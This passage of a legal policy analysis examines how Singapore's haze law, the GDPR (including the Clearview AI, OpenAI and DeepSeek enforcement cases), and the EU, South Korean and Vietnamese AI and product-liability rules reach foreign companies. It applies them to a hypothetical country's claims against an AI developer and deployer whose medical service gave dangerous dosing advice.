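The hardest thing to prove would normally be who lit a fire in a remote part of another country. Section 8 deals with this through a series of rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves them. Suppose a café owner in Singapore loses two weeks of business because of the haze. She sues a plantation company in Sumatra and its parent company, headquartered in Singapore.

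1. She proves that there was haze pollution, using the official air quality readings.
2. She proves that a fire was burning on a particular block of land in Sumatra, and that satellite and weather data show its smoke moving towards Singapore. The court then presumes that the haze included smoke from that fire, even if hundreds of other fires were burning.
3. She produces a map on which the plantation company owns or occupies the block, and the court presumes that it does. The map has to come from a foreign government or one of its agencies, from someone who received an official demand for information, or from a source that Singapore has approved in regulations.
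4. The court now presumes that the plantation company caused or contributed to the haze, or condoned the conduct of whoever did.
5. She proves that the parent company takes part in managing the plantation company. The court extends the presumption to the parent.

A claimant under Singapore's haze law does not need a witness who saw someone light the fire. The plantation company has to explain the fire, which is reasonable because it has people on the land and the claimant does not. If the company proves that strangers lit the fire against its instructions, it has a defence to the claim that it caused the haze, but it may still have to show that it did what it reasonably could to put the fire out.

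Despite the presumptions, she must still prove her loss by showing that smoke kept her customers away. The judge must then decide how much of that loss to attribute to one fire among hundreds, and the Act has no rule for dividing it. A patient with asthma would have a similar problem, because the presumptions connect the company to the haze but do not establish that the haze caused a particular attack.

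Maps of plantation concessions are another weak point. Indonesia has been reluctant to release its official ones, and maps from different sources may disagree about who holds a piece of land. *Toward clearer skies*, a paper on regulating the haze, also warns of substantial challenges in implementing the Act, including the evidence needed against companies. Malaysia's government cited a similar difficulty when it dropped plans for its own haze law in November 2023, as Inquirer's *Malaysia drops plans for proposed transborder haze pollution bill* reports. A day later the environment ministry said it was "not closing the door", according to SAYS's *Environment Ministry Makes A U-Turn On Cross-Border Air Pollution Law*, but it gave no timetable.

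### Notices and the problem of delivering them

Singapore's officials can issue two kinds of notice before any trial. Under section 9, the Director-General of Environmental Protection can tell a company to send firefighters, stop burning or submit a plan for putting out a fire. The Director-General needs only an opinion that the company is involved and data showing that the smoke is likely to move towards Singapore. A company that ignores such a notice commits no separate offence and risks only the additional daily fine if a court later convicts it over the haze.

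Under section 10, officials can demand documents and information by notice, and ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The 2014 Act allowed officials to send these notices to people outside Singapore but made them hard to deliver. If a company had no place of business in Singapore and had not agreed to another method of delivery, an official had to hand the notice in person to one of its directors or other officers while that officer was in Singapore. The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice was a S$5,000 fine and a month in prison. The fine is negligible for a large plantation group, although a director may take the prospect of prison more seriously.

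These restrictions were probably deliberate. A Singaporean official who delivers a legal demand in Jakarta without Indonesia's consent may be exercising enforcement jurisdiction on Indonesian territory. Singapore avoided that problem by waiting for directors to visit, but its investigations then depended on whether the people under investigation came to Singapore.

### Twelve years without a prosecution

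Singapore first used the Act during the severe haze of 2015. *International law and ASEAN approach on transboundary haze pollution* (Nurhidayah, 2015) reports that Singapore had taken action against five Indonesian companies by November, and lists the paper producer Asia Pulp & Paper among those that received preventive notices. In 2016, the National Environment Agency obtained a court warrant for a director of an Indonesian company who had received a notice while in Singapore but had failed to attend an interview. The director had already left the country, so the warrant would be useful only if the director returned.

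Singapore had not prosecuted any company under the Act when CNA's *The challenges facing Singapore's haze law* appeared on 30 October 2026. No court appears to have awarded damages under section 6 either, so the civil half of the law has not been properly tested. A café owner who lost two weeks of profits has little reason to be the first to sue a plantation group, especially if she may have to collect any damages in Indonesia.

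A law can work without prosecutions if companies change their behaviour to avoid them. According to a commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Singapore's law to hold companies liable for transboundary environmental & health impacts*, the Act's greatest value was the "degree of compliance" from companies that had answered preventive notices. This is some evidence for the Act, but it covers only companies that chose to reply. Singapore's skies were also clearer in most years after 2015, but rainfall affects the number of fires, and Indonesia tightened its own enforcement after that year's disaster, so the Act's effect would be very hard to isolate. Any deterrent effect it had was not enough to prevent the haze of 2026.

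### Whether Singapore had the right

Indonesia's environment minister, Siti Nurbaya Bakar, publicly objected to the 2016 warrant, arguing that the ASEAN agreement was multilateral and gave Singapore no basis for entering Indonesia's legal domain over forest fires. On that view, a country that has joined a regional agreement should deal with its neighbours through that agreement and let them deal with their own companies.

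S. Jayakumar, a former foreign and law minister of Singapore, and the diplomat Tommy Koh replied in June 2016 in a Straits Times article, *Sovereignty, jurisdiction and international law*. They argued that international law permits a country's laws to apply abroad in some circumstances, and that the Act was "unusual but not unprecedented". They also cited Vivian Balakrishnan's 2014 assurance to Parliament that the Act was meant to complement other countries' laws and enforcement, not replace them.

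Jayakumar and Koh have the stronger argument on jurisdiction to legislate. Smoke crosses the border and enters people's lungs in Singapore, so the case is closer to a shot fired across a border than to an economic effect such as a rise in the price of aluminium. Indonesian law already prohibits companies from clearing land by fire, so a company can easily obey both countries' laws. The ASEAN agreement does not mention company liability, but that omission is not obviously a promise not to legislate on it.

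The minister's objection is stronger against some of the Act's investigative powers. Detaining a director who visits Singapore is an act on Singapore's own territory, though it may annoy Indonesia. Demanding documents kept in Sumatra, under threat of prison, comes closer to enforcement abroad. The Act also lacks a defence for a company that Indonesia has already punished for the same fire. A Singaporean court could take the earlier penalty into account in sentencing, but Indonesia might reasonably want that protection in the statute. C should consider including such a defence in an AI law, because victims would lose nothing if it applied to fines but not to compensation.

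A victim whose case raises no question of sovereignty still has to deal with private international law, the rules on which court hears a cross-border case, whose law it applies and where its judgment takes effect. Chong and Schacherer find that the Act leaves practical issues on all three points. Section 6 gives the café owner a claim in Singapore regardless of Indonesian law, but she generally needs the court's permission to serve it on a company abroad. If she wins, the judgment has no automatic effect in Indonesia. Listiningrum (2018), in *Transboundary civil litigation for victims of Southeast Asian haze pollution*, suggests that victims may do better to sue in the country where the fire started.

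### The haze of 2026 and the new powers

*Singapore strengthens transboundary haze law with expanded investigative powers, stiffer penalties* (Lim, 2026) reports that Singapore's air in September and October 2026 was its worst since 2015, with the pollution index passing 200 at one point. The National Environment Agency sent preventive notices to ten Indonesian companies, most of which grow oil palm or trees for paper pulp. Three of the ten supply Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), according to Eco-Business' *Singapore widens haze crackdown to Kalimantan, targeting 10 Indonesian firms*.

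On 23 October, the agency demanded information from ten companies registered in Singapore, including the palm-oil companies Wilmar International and First Resources and parts of Sinar Mas, the Indonesian conglomerate to which APP belongs. These companies were much easier to reach than the director had been in 2016. All ten sent their top executives to a meeting with ministers on 28 October and promised to cooperate (CNA, *Summoned to meeting with Singapore leaders*, 2026). The government then appointed a panel of outside assessors to examine the companies' links to the fires. Five companies had accepted assessors by 31 October (Wong, *Haze probe*, 2026), and three more agreed on 2 November to cooperate at their own cost (Goh, *Haze probe*, 2026). No law at that point required any of them to accept an assessor.

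Two days later, Parliament passed the amendments in a single sitting, after a six-hour debate. The maximum fine rose tenfold, to S$1 million a day and S$20 million overall. Several of the other changes deal with the failures of the previous twelve years:

| Subject | 2014 Act | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Officials demand documents and depend largely on companies to supply them | Officials can also order a suspected company to appoint assessors whom they choose, with a fine of up to S$20 million for refusing |
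| Delivering notices | Information demands go by hand to an officer of the company, unless it agrees to another method | Officials can use email, the agency's website or the media |
| Absent defendants | A warrant is of little use while a director stays abroad | Hearings can go ahead without the accused |
| Pressure outside court | None comparable | The minister can restrict a company's business dealings |

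*Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026) describes the first three changes, along with new powers of arrest inside Singapore and a higher standard for companies that rely on the Act's defences. Grace Fu, the environment minister, acknowledged that electronic notices might not make anyone cooperate. The notices do prevent a company from stalling an investigation just by keeping its directors out of Singapore. But even if Singapore convicts an absent defendant, it cannot collect the fine in Indonesia.

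The power to restrict business dealings may matter most. Begum (2026), in *Singapore's stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies 'corporate pariahs'*, explains that the minister can designate, or officially list, a company after a conviction, but also on suspicion of an offence, for ignoring a notice or because of an assessor's adverse report. The government can then prohibit others from supplying the company with goods and services, including financial services. It can also warn the company's business partners, such as shops that sell its paper, to clean up their supply chains. Simon Tay, who chairs the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, considers the power to restrict business dealings more significant than any fine.

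Designation avoids the problem of collecting money abroad, since the government gives its orders to banks and suppliers in Singapore. It is also a severe measure against a company that no court has found responsible. Eugene Tan, a law academic at Singapore Management University, told Begum that he would not be surprised if the 20 companies that received notices hired lawyers and fought hard. He also questions how well companies can audit their supply chains when reliable information from the plantations is scarce.

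The government said the amendments would let it act before smoke reaches Singapore. Section 9 already allowed preventive notices while the smoke was still over Indonesia, but a company faced liability only if haze pollution then occurred in Singapore. Tseng (2026) therefore overstates the change a little in *Singapore's haze law gets sharper teeth. Will it finally bite?*, which says that Singapore previously had to wait until its skyline had faded. The important change seems to be that a threat of haze can now lead to more serious consequences. One member of parliament, Hazlina Abdul Halim, asked the government to define how much risk was enough (CNA, *Hazlina Abdul Halim on Transboundary Haze Pollution (Amendment) Bill*, 2026). Her question also matters for C's claim to jurisdiction, because the effects principle is easier to defend once someone has been hurt.

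Members nevertheless passed the bill unanimously. Fu called the new law "not a silver bullet" and stressed that Singapore still needed its neighbours' cooperation, according to CNA's *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial* (2026). By then, Indonesia and Singapore were openly disagreeing about the haze.

About a week after the vote, no designation had been made. Eco-Business' *Will Singapore's tougher haze law follow the money?* argued that the law's impact would depend on whether the first orders reached the groups behind the fires. By early December, there was still no public sign of a designation, a charge or a civil suit. It is too early to judge the amendments, since the assessors have only just begun.

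The direction of the reform is discouraging for supporters of liability. Tseng told Begum that the amendments turn an act based on liability into one aimed at prevention and investigation. After twelve years without a fine under the Act, Singapore strengthened officials' powers much more than victims' position. An assessor's report might help the café owner if she can obtain it, but she would receive no money from a fine or a designation.

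### From smoke to software

C could borrow the structure of section 8, but its presumption would have to rest on different facts. A presumption helps a victim only if she can prove the facts that trigger it. The café owner can use satellite images that the plantation company does not control. The patients in the blood-thinner case have their medical records and whatever answers they saved, but the full logs are on the deployer's servers. C might therefore presume that the advice caused a patient's bleeding if she proves that the service recommended a dangerous dose and that she took it. The deployer could rebut the presumption with its logs and her medical history. To link the service to a developer, C would also need something like the concession map, such as a public record of which model each medical service uses.

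The rule on managing another company would not apply to the developer, which does not run the deployer's business, but would apply to a parent company that had set up the deployer as a subsidiary with few assets. The rule on condoning is more promising. Adapted to AI, it could make a developer liable for failing to prevent a harmful use that was a reasonably foreseeable result of its own conduct, unless it had taken all reasonable measures. A developer that licensed its model for medical advice but never tested it on common drugs would have trouble showing that it had taken such measures.

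Preventive notices might work better for AI than for fires. Even a willing company may need weeks to put out burning peat. The deployer could correct its service, or block users in C, within hours of an email from C's health ministry. If it did neither, the notice would also be strong evidence that it knew of the danger when later patients were injured.

Singapore's greatest advantage, and one that is harder to copy, is that many plantation groups have their headquarters, stock-market listings or banks there. This helps explain why eight of the ten companies accepted assessors before the law required it. Singapore might have similar influence over some AI companies, since OpenAI and Google have offices there. C has no such influence over either company in the blood-thinner case. It could stop its banks from passing subscription payments to the deployer, but designating the developer would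 mainly deprive C's own businesses of a useful model. C could move closer to Singapore's position by making foreign AI companies appoint a local representative, who must answer for them, as a condition of serving its residents.

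## Serving or monitoring a country's residents: data-protection law

C's claim to legislate is stronger against a company that chose to deal with C's residents. Lawyers call this ground targeting, which means directing a product or service at a country's residents. C has to show what the company did to reach them, such as advertising in C or charging in C's currency, whereas the effects principle requires C to show what happened to people on its territory. Unlike a plantation company, which may want nothing from the people who breathe its smoke, a company that sells subscriptions in C expects to profit there and so should expect C's law to apply to the sales.

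The most influential law of this kind is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 2018, it has governed most collection, storage and use of personal data, together called processing. Each member state has a regulator that can order a company to stop processing data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Three routes into the GDPR

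Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to a company that has an establishment in the EU, offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behaviour there.

An establishment can be very small. In a judgment on OpenAI, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) quotes the test of Italy's highest civil court, under which a stable organisation in Italy with some real activity, however minimal, is enough. If C copied this route, its law would reach neither company in the blood-thinner case, since neither has a presence in C.

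A company with no establishment in the EU still comes under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there, whether or not they pay. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough on its own. The regulation's preamble lists signs that a company intends to serve them, such as using a member state's language or currency. The deployer's subscriptions easily count as such an offer.

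The developer offers nothing to anyone in C, but Article 3 also covers processing "related to" an offer. If the model answers patients' questions on the developer's servers, the developer is handling their data for a service aimed at C. This argument fails if the deployer runs the model on its own machines, because the developer then never handles the patients' data.

The monitoring rule might cover the deployer too, if its service records a patient's doses and symptoms from week to week. It might cover the developer if the developer keeps the conversations and builds profiles of the people in them. This route is the least like ordinary targeting, since a company can monitor people without wanting them as customers.

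### Representatives and compensation

Article 27 requires most companies that fall under the GDPR only because they offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor their behaviour there, to appoint a representative in a member state where some of those people live. Regulators and residents can send letters and legal demands to the representative. With such a representative, Singapore would not have had to wait for directors to visit. Some AI statutes now impose a similar duty.

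The representative may not have to pay anything. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court held that a claimant could not sue a representative for breaches by the American company it represented. C could require representatives to pay under its own statute, but foreign companies might then struggle to find one unless they also provided insurance or a deposit.

Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage from a breach of the GDPR. The claimant must prove the breach, the damage and the causal link between them. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If two companies are responsible, each owes the claimant the full amount and can then recover a share from the other. The patients could therefore collect everything from whichever company had the money.

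Courts are still deciding how slight the damage can be. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports that in October 2026 the UK Supreme Court took up whether modest distress after a data breach can justify compensation. Patients with internal bleeding would meet any such threshold, but they might well fail to prove a breach of data-protection law. Dangerous advice is not obviously a misuse of personal data, although a patient could argue that a wrong dose recorded against her name is inaccurate data about her. C would do better to borrow the GDPR's rules on scope and compensation and attach them to a duty to give safe advice.

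### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, based in New York, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and converts each face into numbers that a computer can compare. A client, usually a police force or security agency, uploads a picture and gets back similar faces with links to where they appeared. Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. The company has no office in the EU. *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (Claims Journal, 2024) reports that Clearview denies having any customers there or being subject to the GDPR.

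Five European regulators have fined it anyway:

| Country | Date | Amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | None known |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | None while Clearview appeals |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Regulator tried and failed to collect |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Regulator tried and failed to collect |
| France, further penalty | May 2023 | €5.2 million | None known |
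| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | None known |

Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports the French and Greek failures. Fortune (2024) describes the second French penalty as a fine for not paying the first, but it punished Clearview for ignoring the order that came with the first fine. The EU penalties total €95.7 million. noyb reports that Clearview challenged none of them and continued as before.

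The Dutch regulator also issued four orders, which the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024) describes as effectively requiring Clearview to cease its current operations in the EU. Ignoring them could cost the company up to €5.1 million more. The regulator also found that Clearview had failed to appoint a representative under Article 27, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, but a company prepared to ignore a €30.5 million fine is unlikely to appoint one.

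Clearview took claimants in its own country more seriously, agreeing in June 2024 to settle privacy lawsuits in Illinois in a deal that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million. An American appeals court has since vacated the settlement, partly over what Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* calls "meager" benefits for the nationwide class. Those claimants are still waiting for their money too, but American courts can reach Clearview's assets.

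### The British case

Clearview contested only the British fine. In October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal accepted that the company's work fell within the GDPR's territorial scope (the places and people it covers). But it ruled that the work fell outside the GDPR's material scope (the activities it covers) because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies. It therefore concluded that the Information Commissioner, the UK regulator, had no jurisdiction.

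In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. The judges held that the exclusion applies only to activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, so a private company does not benefit from it merely by serving foreign governments. They also read Article 3 broadly, holding that a company can monitor behaviour by automatically collecting and sorting data for someone else to use later, without any person watching. They also held that a company's processing can be "related to" monitoring by another company or a government agency.

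The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the merits, but in December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. More than four years after the fine, no British court or tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law.

*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the appeal's three grounds, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. Clearview argues that it does not monitor anyone itself, that its processing does not relate to its clients' monitoring, and that services to foreign states fall outside the GDPR in any case.

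The middle ground matters most for C, because the developer supplies the deployer in roughly the way Clearview supplies the police. If the Court of Appeal agrees with the Upper Tribunal, C could cite the judgment to argue that a customer's conduct can bring a supplier under the law. The comparison is limited, though, because Clearview holds pictures of people in Britain, while the developer may hold nothing about anyone in C.

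The Upper Tribunal's reading also brings monitoring close to a test based on effects alone. Clearview collected whatever faces it could find, without singling out British ones, and some were bound to belong to people in Britain. A company that gathers data indiscriminately from the whole internet could therefore come under the law of every country with a similar monitoring rule. Critics make much the same complaint about the effects principle.

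### Pursuing the directors

With its fine unpaid, the Dutch regulator turned to the people who run Clearview. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are already liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and consciously choose not to, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. That standard would be hard to meet in many cases, but five regulators had told Clearview's management that the company was breaking the law. There is still no public sign that the Dutch regulator has fined a director.

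On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime. noyb hopes prosecutors will use EU-wide procedures, so that Clearview's executives would risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. No charge has become public.

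An executive who never visits Europe can ignore this threat, much as the Indonesian director could ignore Singapore's warrant by staying away. The threat might work better on a company that hopes to expand in Europe, or on executives with family or investments there.

### How far an order may reach

A country with clear jurisdiction over a company may still go too far in what it orders the company to do. In 2016, France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove certain links from the results of searches on a person's name on all its sites worldwide. Google had removed them only from its European sites.

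In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require removal worldwide. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all the member states and, if necessary, take steps that prevented or seriously discouraged people in the EU from finding them on other versions. The Court noted that many countries outside the EU have no such right to removal, or strike a different balance between privacy and access to information. But it held that EU law did not prohibit national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing those interests. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

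An award of damages to patients in C raises little difficulty of this kind, since it does not restrict what people in A or B may read or use. C could also order the deployer to block the service in C until it fixes the dosing errors. An order to retrain the developer's model would be much more intrusive because it would change the model for users everywhere.

For some AI systems, an order's effects cannot easily be limited to one country. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business. The company presumably cannot tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain. C's courts should expect developers to make similar arguments about removing one country's data from a trained model, and should not accept them without evidence.

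### OpenAI and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, when OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their data used for training and added age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante lifted the ban but, in a decision dated 2 November 2024, fined the company €15 million for breaches around the launch.

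OpenAI sued to annul the fine. In March 2025, the Tribunale di Roma suspended it on condition that a bank or insurer guaranteed the full amount, and OpenAI supplied the guarantee. If the fine had been upheld, Italy could have collected from the guarantor without going to an American court. C should copy this condition, although it works only on a company that seeks relief from C's courts.

On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the fine because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, under which a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that establishment is. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland,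 and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland has none, there may be no regulator that can punish breaches dating from the launch of ChatGPT. C's own statute would avoid this gap because C would not have to defer to a lead regulator abroad. But if C's regional agreement later adopted a one-stop shop, C should insist that the date of the injury decides which country handles the case.

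DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disputed that the GDPR applied to it. When the Garante questioned it in January 2025, the company replied that it had not entered the Italian market and had removed its app from Italian app stores. But its website still worked in Italy, and so did the app for people who had already registered. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service there and banned it on 30 January. The company named an EU representative only in late May. The ban was still in force in March 2026.

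In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator and was back in service within ten weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) attributes the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to the company's commercial interests. Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model, so the company could do without the Italian market.

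### Fines imposed and fines collected

Unlike Clearview, which ignored a fine, large companies with EU subsidiaries usually appeal. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission handles many of the biggest cases. The fines on its list, last updated in April 2026, total €4.04 billion, of which it has collected about €20 million (0.5%). Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection until the court decides.

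That percentage makes the system look worse than it is, because 12 of the 35 fines listed are under appeal and those 12 account for more than 99% of the money. Companies and public bodies have paid 21 of the other 23, including €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter, and the remaining two await confirmation in court. TheStory.ie's *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected* reports that the Commission considers none of its fines uncollectable. Companies with an Irish presence usually pay once a fine is final, but the largest fines are not yet final. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reports a further Irish fine of €403 million against Google in September.

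Some of the large fines may never become final. In March 2026, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

A subsidiary gives regulators power over a company's conduct as well as its money. In August 2024, the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended within weeks.

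Other countries have found the GDPR's legal reach easy to copy. Thailand's data-protection law covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Thailand or monitor them there, and China's covers those that serve people in China or analyse their behaviour. Governments with such laws would find it awkward to deny C the same right, at least over the deployer. But European regulators have collected fines overwhelmingly from companies and public bodies with a local presence.

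Clearview's record may still make C's prospects look worse than they are. Clearview was fined, and foreign courts generally refuse to collect another state's fines, but they sometimes enforce awards of compensation. C could also require foreign companies to leave a deposit before selling AI services to its residents. The deployer might pay the deposit to keep its subscribers, but the developer would have no reason to.

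## AI laws that already reach foreign companies

If C wrote an AI law for companies abroad, it would be following the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, which have passed AI laws that cover foreign developers or deployers. A bill in the United States Congress would do the same. For the patients, the important question is whether such a law lets them claim compensation themselves or only lets officials punish the company.

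### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties fall on the "provider", a company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. In the blood-thinner case, the company in A is the provider of the model and the company in B is the provider of the medical service. The Act applies to providers that place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever their offices are.

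The Act also covers foreign companies if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a French bank sends loan applications to a company in B, which scores them on its own servers and sends back only the scores. The company comes under the Act even though its AI system never enters the EU. The preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, but the article does not include that word. The rule is close to targeting if courts require intent, and close to the effects principle if they don't. In the second case, a company could come under the Act because a customer forwarded an AI-generated report to someone in the EU.

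The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover developers in roughly the same position as the one in A. If a developer supplies a general-purpose model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a system for sale in the EU, the developer still counts as the model's provider unless it clearly excluded the EU market. The guidelines don't bind courts, but C could put the same rule in its own statute. The developer in A would then have to choose between answering for its model in C and forbidding its customers to use it there.

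Since August 2025, a developer outside the EU has had to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, although most open-source models are exempt. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the authorities. It must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the AI Act.

Providers of high-risk AI systems will also need a representative, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. A dosing service would probably fall in this later group because it would be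 a medical device. Two additional bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

None of these rules gives an injured person a claim for damages, so she needs another law to seek compensation. She can complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a broader scope. According to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), an American think tank, Article 4 extends the act to activities abroad that affect the South Korean market or users there. This applies the effects principle without requiring the effect to be substantial or foreseeable.

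The narrower duty to appoint a representative applies to foreign AI companies that have no address or place of business in South Korea and pass at least one of several thresholds. The U.S. International Trade Administration lists total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in South Korea. A company that has paid a fine for ignoring an official order may also need a representative.

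According to the lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the representative works mainly with the ministry. It submits safety results for the most advanced AI systems, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and helps keep the required documents accurate. If it breaks the law while doing this work, the breach counts as the company's. None of these tasks involves paying an injured user.

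The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won, or about $13,000. Breaches of the rules on high-impact AI can bring fines of up to 30 million won, but only if the company ignores an order to correct them, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the ministry planned to defer fines for at least a year.

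By 7 August 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had appointed and registered a representative, according to 이 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. Google was still correcting its application, and OpenAI had not completed the process. People in the industry thought foreign companies saw no urgency because they were already in regular contact with the ministry. C can learn little from this about how companies would respond to a serious penalty, because none yet risked even a small one.

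The list of the act's articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes criminal penalties and administrative fines but nothing on compensation. At a seminar in November 2026, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said the act did not deal adequately with victims' losses or with how developers and operators should share responsibility (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). He wanted lawmakers to work out how existing damages law and insurance could fill the gap.

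A separate consumer law may help users more. Korea's Fair Trade Commission requires large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint a representative by 21 January 2027, according to *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026). The representative will be a contact point for both consumer disputes and regulators.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

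The closest model for C's law is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which is not specifically about AI. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that first go on the EU market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. Many summaries use the original wording, "after 9 December". That wording would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

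The new directive expressly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Rules on disclosure and presumptions make this easier to prove. She can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to other property unless she used it only for work, and the loss of data that she did not use for work. A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

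The directive gives the injured person several possible defendants:

1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, wherever it is based.
2. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable too, if the product's manufacturer built the component in or agreed to someone else doing so. A component can be intangible, so an AI model can be one.
3. If either manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable.
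4. If the EU has no importer or representative for the product, liability passes to the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or dispatches goods for others.
5. If the injured person cannot identify any of these in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same rule applies to some online platforms.

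Suppose a kettle from a factory outside the EU burns a customer in Spain. She can claim from the Spanish importer, which can then try to recover the money from the factory. The importer therefore has to handle the cross-border lawsuit, and it is better able to do so than the customer because it chose the supplier and could have asked for a guarantee.

The English High Court held that a GDPR representative did not have to pay for the foreign company's breaches, but the Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer's representative liable for damage caused by a defective product. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate from a manufacturer to carry out specified tasks, and a representative under the AI Act appears to fit that definition. If courts agree, the person who keeps a foreign developer's documents for officials could also owe compensation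 to people its model injures. Professional representatives would presumably demand insurance or a large fee for that risk.

### The directive the EU abandoned

The Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered claims based on fault, where the victim has to show that someone was careless or broke a rule. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year.

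Fault-based claims therefore remain under the 27 member states' own laws, which the Product Liability Directive leaves in place. People whose losses fall outside the directive depend on those laws. For example, someone who loses savings through a chatbot's bad advice has no injury or damaged property to claim for. A patient who blames a hospital for using a defective diagnostic tool also has to rely on national law, because the hospital usually did not manufacture the tool.

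The withdrawal harmed victims less than the proposal's title suggests. The directive would have made existing claims under national law easier to prove, but it would not have created a new right to compensation.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, covers both regulation and compensation. The government's news portal, VGP, has published an English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Vietnam belongs to ASEAN, whose AI guide is voluntary, so the law is an example of a member state setting binding rules of its own.

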